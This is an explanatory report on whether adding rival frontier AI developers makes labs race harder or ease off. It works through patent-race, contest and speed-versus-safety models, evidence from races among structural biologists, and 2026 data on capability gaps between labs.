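# How the Number and Strength of Rivals Affect Racing Among Frontier AI Developers

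## What a race between AI developers is, and what a rival can change

Frontier developers are the handful of companies whose best artificial intelligence models are at or close to the most capable in the world. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train new models every few months and sell access to them. People often describe the companies as racing each other.

In a race between AI developers, some reward goes to whoever arrives first, so each developer has a reason to hurry that it would not have if it were alone. The finish line might be a system that can do the work of human scientists, and the prize might be lasting commercial leadership. A developer's racing incentive is what it gains by going slightly faster, given what its rivals do. Racing worries people who study AI safety because time and computing power spent on making a model safe could have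 gone into making it more capable. Racing also makes it harder for developers to slow down. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that people in the industry object that a lab that slows its research may lose its leadership to a rival.

It is harder to say how much the number and strength of those rivals matter. Suppose one developer, the leader, has the best model, and a second, the follower, could match it in about three months. Then a third company, the entrant, joins the race perhaps nine months behind the leader. The leader might hurry more because another company could now beat it. It might also decide that the prize is less worth pursuing, or that the entrant is too far behind to matter. The entrant could even improve the leader's chance of winning if its main effect is to discourage the follower.

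### Four outcomes that can come apart

People arguing about racing can easily confuse four things: the leader's chance of winning, the leader's effort, the date at which anyone finishes, and the risk that developers take on the way. The leader's effort means the resources it puts into speed, such as money or research compute (the chips and electricity used to build better models). The finish date depends on every developer's effort combined.

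A patent race shows how these separate. This is an economic model in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. In its simplest form each firm has a constant arrival rate: its chance per unit of time of making the winning discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. Write h₁ for the first firm's rate, h₂ for the second's, and so on. Then

chance that firm i is first = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

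Each firm's chance of making the discovery first is proportional to its rate. Because the rates never change, that chance is the same whether the discovery comes in the first month or the fortieth. The average wait until some firm succeeds is one divided by the sum of the rates.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The leader has a rate of 6% a month, the follower 3% and the entrant 1%. More effort means a higher rate, so the rate can stand in for effort. The example also assumes that companies that are behind skimp on safety, so the finished system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the leader builds it, 10% if the follower does and 20% if the entrant does.

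| Situation | Monthly rates (leader, follower, entrant) | Leader's chance of winning | Average wait until anyone finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 6%, 3%, none | 67% | 11.1 months | 6.7% |
| Entrant joins, nobody reacts | 6%, 3%, 1% | 60% | 10.0 months | 8.0% |
| Entrant joins, the other two speed up | 7%, 4%, 1% | 58% | 8.3 months | 7.9% |
| Entrant joins, the other two ease off | 5.5%, 2.8%, 1% | 59% | 10.8 months | 8.1% |
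| Entrant joins, the follower halves its rate | 6%, 1.5%, 1% | 71% | 11.8 months | 7.6% |

When a new rival enters and the leader and follower both ease off, someone still finishes sooner than before, and the risk is greater. So evidence that rivals make each developer try less hard would not show that they make the race slower or safer. When the follower halves its rate and the leader keeps its own, the leader's chance of winning rises and the finish comes later, but the risk is still higher than it was without the entrant.

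In the table, risk depends only on who wins, whereas in Gan's model it builds up along the way. Using a dangerous model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with each step in capability. Safety research reduces both risks as it accumulates. Slowing down gives that research more time but also adds months of exposure, and which effect is larger depends on the case. A lab that cuts the share of its compute going to capability research from 50% to 25% delays its arrival only from 18 months to about 22, because its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. If every lab carries its own fixed hazard, adding labs can lead each one to put a smaller share of its compute into capability research while the total risk still rises. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario rather than from measurements, so the results are good evidence that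 these effects can occur but weak evidence of their size.

### Contests, and what happens when rivals respond

The other basic tool is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It uses a contest function, a formula that turns all the contestants' efforts into each one's chance of winning. With xᵢ for contestant i's effort,

chance that contestant i wins = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

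The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in effort improves the odds of winning. If r is 1, the formula matches the patent-race formula, with effort in place of the arrival rate. If r is very large, whoever puts in the most effort is almost certain to win.

A weak entrant matters less when the race is more decisive. Suppose two developers make efforts of 6 and 3, and a third enters with an effort of 1 while the others keep theirs fixed. With decisiveness, r, at 2, the entrant lowers the leader's chance of winning only from 80% to 78%. With r at one half, where extra effort counts for less and luck for more, the leader's chance falls from 59% to 47%. Someone who thinks a slight lead in AI will decide the race should therefore worry less about weak entrants than someone who thinks a breakthrough could come from any developer.

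Neither formula can directly represent a three-month lead. A Tullock contest gives the odds of winning but not when anyone finishes. The patent race includes time but ignores past work, so a firm that has worked for three years is no closer to success than one that started this morning. One can translate the lead into a higher rate or, as Gan does, make the chance of winning depend on the labs' arrival dates.

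The formulas also take everyone's effort as given, and this limitation matters more for the question about the entrant. If nobody's effort changes, an entrant can only hurt the leader, because it adds to the bottom of the fraction but not the top. An entrant can help a leader whose effort stays the same only if it makes the follower cut its effort by more than the entrant adds. Whether the follower would do that depends on the equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each developer, in which none could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on the value of the prize, the cost of effort and how decisive the contest is.

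### The field at the end of 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI development, counted five companies among the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) found that these five had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026, though the leading Chinese labs compete globally with less. The gap in resources is large. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

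Gaps in capability are harder to measure than gaps in money. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the scores themselves are arbitrary, and only the differences between models are meaningful. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's trend line, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

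In June 2026, two companies were tied for the lead. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored about 155, which put them roughly five months behind at the trend rate of improvement. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7, ahead of Grok 4.3 Beta at 148.9.

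The top position changes hands often. GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023. In the same data, 17 models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days. Some of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so counting only the clear ones would give somewhat longer leads.

The order also depends on the measure. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI reported ratings from Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI (the earlier name for Grok's developer) 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. As such ratings are usually interpreted, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time. The developers are much closer together here than in Epoch AI's scores, probably because many everyday questions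 don't need the strongest model.

By autumn the frontier had advanced. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on September 4. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia scores at 174 on a scale where GPT-4 scores 122. If that score is comparable with the June figures, the best score rose 13 points from April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, to November. At the earlier pace, that rise would have taken most of a year.

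Most of the developers further back publish their best work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. These models matter here because they are cheap and widely used, and because they are the field's closest equivalent to the entrant in the example. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag was six months.

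Other estimates are similar. In September Mozilla, which advocates open models, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares models on a fixed version of one index. In his figures for December 3, which appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matches a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag looks longer for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October.

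The evidence is less clear on whether the gap is now growing. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Hindustan Times described as only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mozilla's report, with data to September 1, put the best open-weight model only three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests between the two comparisons, which may explain part of the apparent widening. The nine-month figure in the Tom's Hardware article is a projection of what tighter controls on chips and copying might do.

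Most of these estimates probably understate the gap. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed labs do not always release their strongest models. The best open-weight developers are probably three to seven months behind the public frontier, depending on the skill, and further behind any stronger models the leaders have not released.

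These distances already matter in arguments about slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as US companies lead Chinese projects. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

People disagree about how a rival at a given distance affects a leader. One view is that each rival adds pressure, so a company like Anthropic races harder whenever another capable developer, such as Moonshot, joins. Another is that each rival reduces what the others can expect to gain, so developers put in less effort as the field fills up. A third is that only the closest rival matters, so Anthropic's pace depends on OpenAI, or whoever else is next behind, and a developer many months back hardly changes it.

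## The case that every added rival makes developers race harder

People who worry about crowded races usually start from the fact that each added rival is another company that could beat a developer. But a developer that is likely to lose may also decide that the race isn't worth its money, so they need to explain why the fear of losing should outweigh the smaller chance of winning. Economists offered one explanation in 1980, and models of AI races have since added others that concern safety more than money.

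### Why a firm spends more when it expects less

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describe a patent race in which each firm pays for its research month by month and stops paying as soon as anyone succeeds. Write x for what a firm spends per month, h(x) for the arrival rate that this spending buys, and a for the combined arrival rate of all its rivals. V is the value of the prize, and r is the discount rate, or how much value a payment loses for each month it comes later. Before any fixed cost of entering, the firm's expected profit from being in the race is

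W = (V·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r)

The numerator is the firm's expected monthly gain, net of its spending. The denominator is larger when the race is likely to end sooner, which leaves the firm fewer months to collect that gain.

The firm's best level of spending is the one at which slightly more or slightly less would make no difference to its profit. That gives the first-order condition

(a + r)·(V·h′(x) − 1) = h(x) − x·h′(x)

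where h′(x) is the extra arrival rate that one more dollar a month would buy. The same condition has a form that is easier to read:

h′(x)·(V − W) = 1

A firm weighs each extra dollar of monthly spending against the slightly better chance it gives of winning now. Winning brings the prize, V, but ends a race that was worth W to the firm, so the firm gains only V − W. A new rival lowers W, which raises V − W, so the firm spends more, as long as extra spending brings diminishing returns. A firm with few rivals can take its time because it will probably still have a chance to win later, but each added rival makes that less likely.

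In a simple case, every added rival raises each firm's spending, but the first few account for most of the increase. Suppose the firms are identical, the arrival rate grows with the square root of spending, and nobody discounts the future. With n firms, each expects to earn V/(2n − 1), and each firm's monthly spending is proportional to the square of (n − 1)/(2n − 1). Going from two firms to three raises each firm's spending by 44%, even though its expected profit falls from a third of the prize to a fifth. The average wait until someone succeeds falls by nearly half. A fourth firm raises each firm's spending by another 15%, and a fifth by only 8%.

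A rival's strength also matters, because each firm responds to a, its rivals' combined arrival rate, and a strong entrant raises that total more than a weak one does. In the formula, a new rival can reduce the pressure only by driving another rival out or making it slow down.

This result depends on firms paying as they go. Glenn Loury had found the opposite a year earlier in a model where firms pay everything at the start. AI developers do both, since they can cut back on experiments and training runs from one month to the next but commit to data centers and chips years ahead. In the pay-as-you-go model, past work also has no effect on a firm's chance of making the discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is why firms in such models compete hard until the discovery.

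### Why risk gets cheaper as the field grows

In Lee and Wilde's race, competitors speed up by spending more money. An AI developer may also be able to speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this trade-off between speed and precaution.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters and the less ground a team gains by skimping on safety.

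Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. The price is an extra ε of disaster risk. But the team pays that price only if it wins, which happens one time in n. At the point where gain and cost balance, s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e·n) and

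chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(e·n)

or zero if μ is at least as large as e·n. With e and μ both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

In this case, the benefit of cutting a corner is the same however many teams there are, but the downside shrinks as teams are added, because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter. The effect can also start suddenly. If μ is 3 and e is 1, two or three teams take every precaution, but adding a fourth raises the risk to 25% and adding a fifth raises it to 40%.

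If all the teams know each other's capabilities, however, a new team affects the risk only if it ranks first or second. Say the best team leads the second-best by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. With e at 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, no matter how many teams rank below second. More teams still raise the risk on average, because with more random draws the top two tend to be closer together.

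In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e·n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Applying the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to two settings gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1: two teams | e = 1, μ = 1: five teams | e = 0.5, μ = 5: two teams | e = 0.5, μ = 5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
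| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams make a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability, enmity is moderate and capability matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Yet each team still becomes less careful as the field grows. With enmity at 0.5, a team whose capability is 1 would choose a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. Even this exception therefore supports the claim that rivals make each other race harder, though it undercuts the further claim that harder racing must end worse.

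AI developers are somewhere between the last two cases, since they can test each other's released models but not the stronger ones that rivals keep private. A bigger problem in applying the model is its assumption that every new team draws its capability from the same range as the others. This fits a newcomer with the money and staff to match anyone, but not one that everybody knows to be months behind. In the case where capabilities are public, such a team would have no effect.

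### Racing for something with negative value

Precautions take resources as well as time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or beat people at a wide range of mental work. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

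When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed. Total speed rises, and so does the chance that AGI, if built, ends in catastrophe. In the real world, a newcomer usually brings money and chips, which could explain a faster race. The fixed pool rules out that explanation, so the race speeds up because each firm changes how it uses the resources it has.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had stayed in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The article suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn publicly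 about the technology and still push hard to develop it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this idea further. In its model, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when players decide how early to deploy, and even a much worse catastrophe would not deter them. That seems too strong for companies that can affect the danger themselves, since a developer that thinks its own haste could cause the catastrophe has at least some reason to slow down.

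If the number of firms drives the danger, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help, and Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Limiting computing power is less straightforward. In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk of catastrophe, but above that number the extra resources raise it. A cap on compute therefore makes more sense in a crowded field than in a small one, where it could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting the ones that remain.

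A government-backed developer that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful, even though it would add a competitor. One plausible reason is that private firms would fear losing to a careful project less than losing to a reckless one, so they would have less to gain by beating it. If so, a new rival's effect on racing depends on how dangerous it would be if it won, as well as on how fast it is. Many people in Washington and San Francisco seem to reason this way about Chinese developers, whose victory they regard as much worse than an American rival's.

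The results of such models depend on their assumptions. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three authors, found that additional players make the race less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds pressures both to rush and to wait. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, which is more likely when their systems rely on similar technology. But a firm may also wait while its rivals do the risky experimenting, since it can learn from their results. A new competitor could therefore give the others a reason to wait.

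### How much one more lab adds

Gan's model is the most detailed attempt to quantify these effects. It covers the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Identical labs each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth B, and the winner also gets a prize, Π. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by exp(κ), so κ (kappa) measures how decisive a head start is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

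The central idea is a hurdle, or how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Suppose that a month of delay by all N labs would lower the industry's cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by an amount M. A single lab then weighs the following:

- Its own delay removes only M/N, because its models account for one Nth of the danger.
- It loses r, since everything it hopes to earn comes a month later.
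- It also loses some of its chance at the prize. When the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying by the prize, Π, and dividing by what the lab expects to be worth, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π stands for Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of the labs' total value.

The lab accepts the delay if M/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

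M ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, r at 0.25% a month and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, so a racing lab will delay by a month only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule slowed every lab together, no lab would lose ground and each would take the full danger into account. The hurdle would then be r, which is 33 times lower.

Adding a lab raises both parts of the racing hurdle. The first part, Nr, grows because each lab is responsible for a smaller fraction of the danger. This resembles the calculation in Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that wins one time in n counts only one nth of the risk it takes. The second part, (N − 1)π, grows because there is one more rival to take the prize from, even though the prize's share of total value, π, shrinks as the number of labs rises. The contest for the prize accounts for more than nine-tenths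 of the increase in the hurdle between two labs and three.

| Racing labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute going to capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan reserves 5% of compute for safety research, so the labs' research shares can't go above 95%, and a fifth lab makes no further difference. The arrival dates change much less than the research shares because every lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

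The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into research. The middle row is therefore an assumption, and only the rows on either side of it are results. Those results depend heavily on κ, which measures how decisive a head start is. If κ were half as large, three labs would put only 8% of their compute into research and the risk would be 49%, lower than for two labs in the table. If κ were twice as large, three labs would race as hard as four do in the table. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead in AI is worth, so the uncertainty about κ matters at least as much as the difference between two labs and four.

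A less visible assumption matters more for the claim that every rival adds pressure. In the table, Gan keeps the industry's total danger the same at a given research share, however many labs there are. Each new lab then makes every existing lab's models count for less of the danger. This isolates the strategic effect of competition, but a newcomer like Moonshot doesn't make Anthropic's models any safer. If each lab instead carries its own fixed hazard, set at the level it has when there are three labs, the hurdle becomes

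3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

With the same inputs, the pressure on each lab is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It eases after three because each added lab lowers the others' chances of winning the prize, while B, the value a lab has whoever wins, stays the same. The prize therefore becomes a smaller part of what each lab cares about. The total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because something can go wrong at more labs.

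That weakens the case for this view, because a fixed hazard per lab seems the more natural assumption, and under that assumption Gan's model supports the claim about effort only up to three labs. The claim about total risk is better supported.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if a firm credibly commits to a slower, safer course. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. If the labs are level and one slows slightly, the others follow only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). Any prize is enough with two labs, but the prize must exceed 3B with three labs, 8B with four and 15B with five. Below those levels, the rivals speed up. One lab's restraint improves the others' odds, which may make extra effort more worthwhile for a lab that had little chance in a crowded field.

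A larger cut by one lab can still lead the others to cut back somewhat. When one of Gan's three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three.

These results apply to labs that start level with the same amount of compute. Labs in Gan's model also fix their research shares at the outset, so they can't speed up when a rival gets close or relax when it falls behind. The model is therefore little help in predicting the effect of a weak entrant. It assumes an entrant as strong as every other lab, which is the kind most likely to affect the race.

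### Evidence from races between scientists

There have been too few races in AI to test these models directly, but there have been thousands in science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A scientist who suspects that another team is working on the same protein has to choose between improving the work and publishing first.

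This field is unusually good for measuring the effects of that choice. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of quality. Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index of how detailed the experimental data were, how well the proposed structure fit those data, and how many implausible angles the protein chain had. They could also see when different teams were working on the same or nearly the same protein at once.

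They needed to measure the competition scientists expected while they worked, which they couldn't do by simply comparing projects that turned out to have rivals with projects that didn't. So they estimated how promising each project looked beforehand by predicting how often other researchers would cite the result. The prediction used facts a scientist would have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Their main sample had 20,434 structures.

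Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of this measure with structures at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race with another team, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, when the work typically took over a year after data collection. Their quality was also about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference, even though these proteins tended to matter most to other scientists.

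Important proteins may be harder to work on, but that probably doesn't fully explain these results. Controlling for size and complexity reduced the difference in quality only slightly, to about 0.6 standard deviations. Comparing projects led by the same scientist reduced it to about 0.5, though the difference in speed was then too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the structures come from federally funded groups whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists', so they have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the results, the link between a protein's promise and lower quality should have been just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker.

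Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers from several fields. Researchers who thought the competition was stronger expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This result supports the causal claim more directly, although it measures only what people say they would do.

This study is good evidence that the threat of a rival makes people hurry and cut corners, but weaker evidence that five rivals have more effect than four. The model behind it has only two scientists, and it represents competition as the chance that the second is in the race at all. The study does suggest that some rivals matter more than others, because scientists hurry more when competitors are likely to have started at about the same time and when the first team gets much more of the credit than the second.

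Later teams often solved the same structures again, and over time they recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually means running a whole new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that since 1971 researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on work that the first team could have done more cheaply by slowing down.

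## The case that added rivals weaken each developer's effort

Every added rival makes a developer less likely to win, and a company has less reason to spend on a race it expects to lose. This dilution argument uses much of the same mathematics as the argument that rivals add pressure, and the two differ in only a few assumptions.

### A prize split more ways

In a Tullock contest with decisiveness at 1, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort. Suppose N equal contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs one unit of money. If one contestant puts in x and its rivals put in Y between them, it expects to gain

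V·x/(x + Y) − x

It stops adding effort when one more unit buys exactly one unit's worth of extra chance, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Since the contestants are equal, Y is (N − 1)x, and each of them spends

x = V(N − 1)/N²

With a prize of 100, that gives:

| Contestants | Each one's spending | Total spending | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Three | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
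| Four | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| Five | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Contestants put in less effort in a larger field because extra effort raises their chance of winning by less. If a contestant's chance of winning is p, raising its effort by 1% raises that chance by p(1 − p) percentage points, which is 0.25 points with two evenly matched contestants but only 0.19 with four. A contestant with no rivals would put in no effort, so the dilution argument applies only to adding a third or later contestant.

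Total spending still rises with every added contestant if the prize stays the same size. But a newcomer that forces prices down might shrink the prize. A third contestant lowers total spending only if it shrinks the prize by more than a quarter, but for a fifth contestant the threshold is only about 6%.

Each contestant's spending rises in proportion to r, which measures how decisive the contest is, but only up to a point. With three contestants and r above 1.5, each would spend more than it could expect to win, so some would do better to stay out. People who think a slight lead will settle the AI race therefore can't rely on these numbers.

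### Paying at the start or along the way

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found dilution in a patent race. As the number of firms rises, each invests less, yet the discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. In the notation used earlier for Lee and Wilde's race, a firm in Loury's race expects

V·h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

Here x is the firm's total spending, all of it paid at the start. Lee and Wilde instead treated x as monthly spending, which moved it inside the fraction, and that change alone reversed Loury's result about effort.

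In both models, a new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning and brings the end of the race closer. The earlier end saves money for a firm that pays along the way, but not for one that paid at the start.

The difference is easy to see in the simple case from the previous section, where the firms are identical, the arrival rate grows with the square root of spending and nobody discounts the future. Setting the two-firm levels to 100 gives:

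| Firms | Paying at the start: each firm's spending | Paying at the start: average wait | Paying along the way: each firm's monthly spending | Paying along the way: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 89 | 71 | 144 | 56 |
| Four | 75 | 58 | 165 | 39 |
| Five | 64 | 50 | 178 | 30 |

The two models disagree less than the table suggests. In the model where firms pay along the way, each firm spends faster in a larger field but for a shorter time, and the total it expects to spend falls from 17% of the prize with two firms to 13% with three. Added rivals therefore reduce each firm's expected total spending in both models. The models disagree about how fast each firm moves, which matters more for AI safety than total spending does.

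In Loury's formula, however, a firm invests more in response to stronger rivals if its own arrival rate is higher than their combined rate plus the discount rate. No firm can meet this condition when all are equal, but a leader far ahead of everyone could.

Frontier developers pay both upfront and running costs. Even after a company has bought its chips, research has a running cost because a chip can't serve customers while it is training the next model. If the race ended, the company could use its research chips to serve paying customers or rent them out, but it couldn't recover what it had spent on the building.

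So the two models probably describe different decisions by the same company. Dilution should affect how much capacity developers plan to build, while pressure should affect the share of existing capacity they give to research. When a company like Moonshot releases a surprisingly strong model, Anthropic can't quickly change the number of data centers it will have next year, but it can change what runs in them. Lee and Wilde's model is therefore the better guide to the first year or so after a rival appears, and Loury's matters more over several years. *A General Model of R&D Competition and Policy* (Dixit, 1988) makes a firm's chance of success depend on both sunk and recurring spending, which is closer to AI than either model alone.

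In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, each firm runs a single project. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) let firms run as many projects as they liked, and found that the number of firms no longer affected the chance of a discovery. In their model, an extra project pays only if every other project fails, no matter who runs the others. If the prize justifies twelve projects, one firm would run all twelve, two would run six each and three would run four each, so added rivals reduce each firm's effort without changing the industry's total.

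This model shows dilution in its purest form, but its assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that if two firms succeed, competition between them wipes out the reward for both, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned large revenues from models of similar ability. It also leaves out timing, so no firm can gain by being first.

### When two players are the worst case

Dilution may also apply when developers race by taking fewer precautions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models N players who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky new technology. Loosening them makes a player's technology stronger in a Tullock contest and has no direct drawback. But if any player goes past a threshold that nobody knows, the technology causes a catastrophe for all the players, so the least careful player determines the risk for everyone.

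A player that is more careful than the least careful one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. It does better to loosen its restrictions to match, so in equilibrium all the players choose the same level of caution. Whether they can stay at a given level depends only on the player that most wants to win, since it has the strongest reason to deviate.

Write π for the value of winning to that player, on a scale where surviving without the prize is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. Write α for decisiveness. A level of restriction can hold only if

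α·π(N − 1)/(N(N + π)) ≤ ε

where ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a player loosens by 1%. The left side is the pressure to loosen.

More players reduce that pressure because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins, while a player that loosens beyond the others still faces the full increase in danger. Its own death is just as bad however many others die, or as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead." A smaller effect works in the other direction, because each player also loses its expected share of the prize, π/N, in a catastrophe, and that share shrinks as the number of players grows.

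The size of the prize decides which effect is stronger. Leaving out α, which only scales the results, the pressure is:

| Players | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | π = 3 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Three | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Four | 0.083 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Five | 0.073 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

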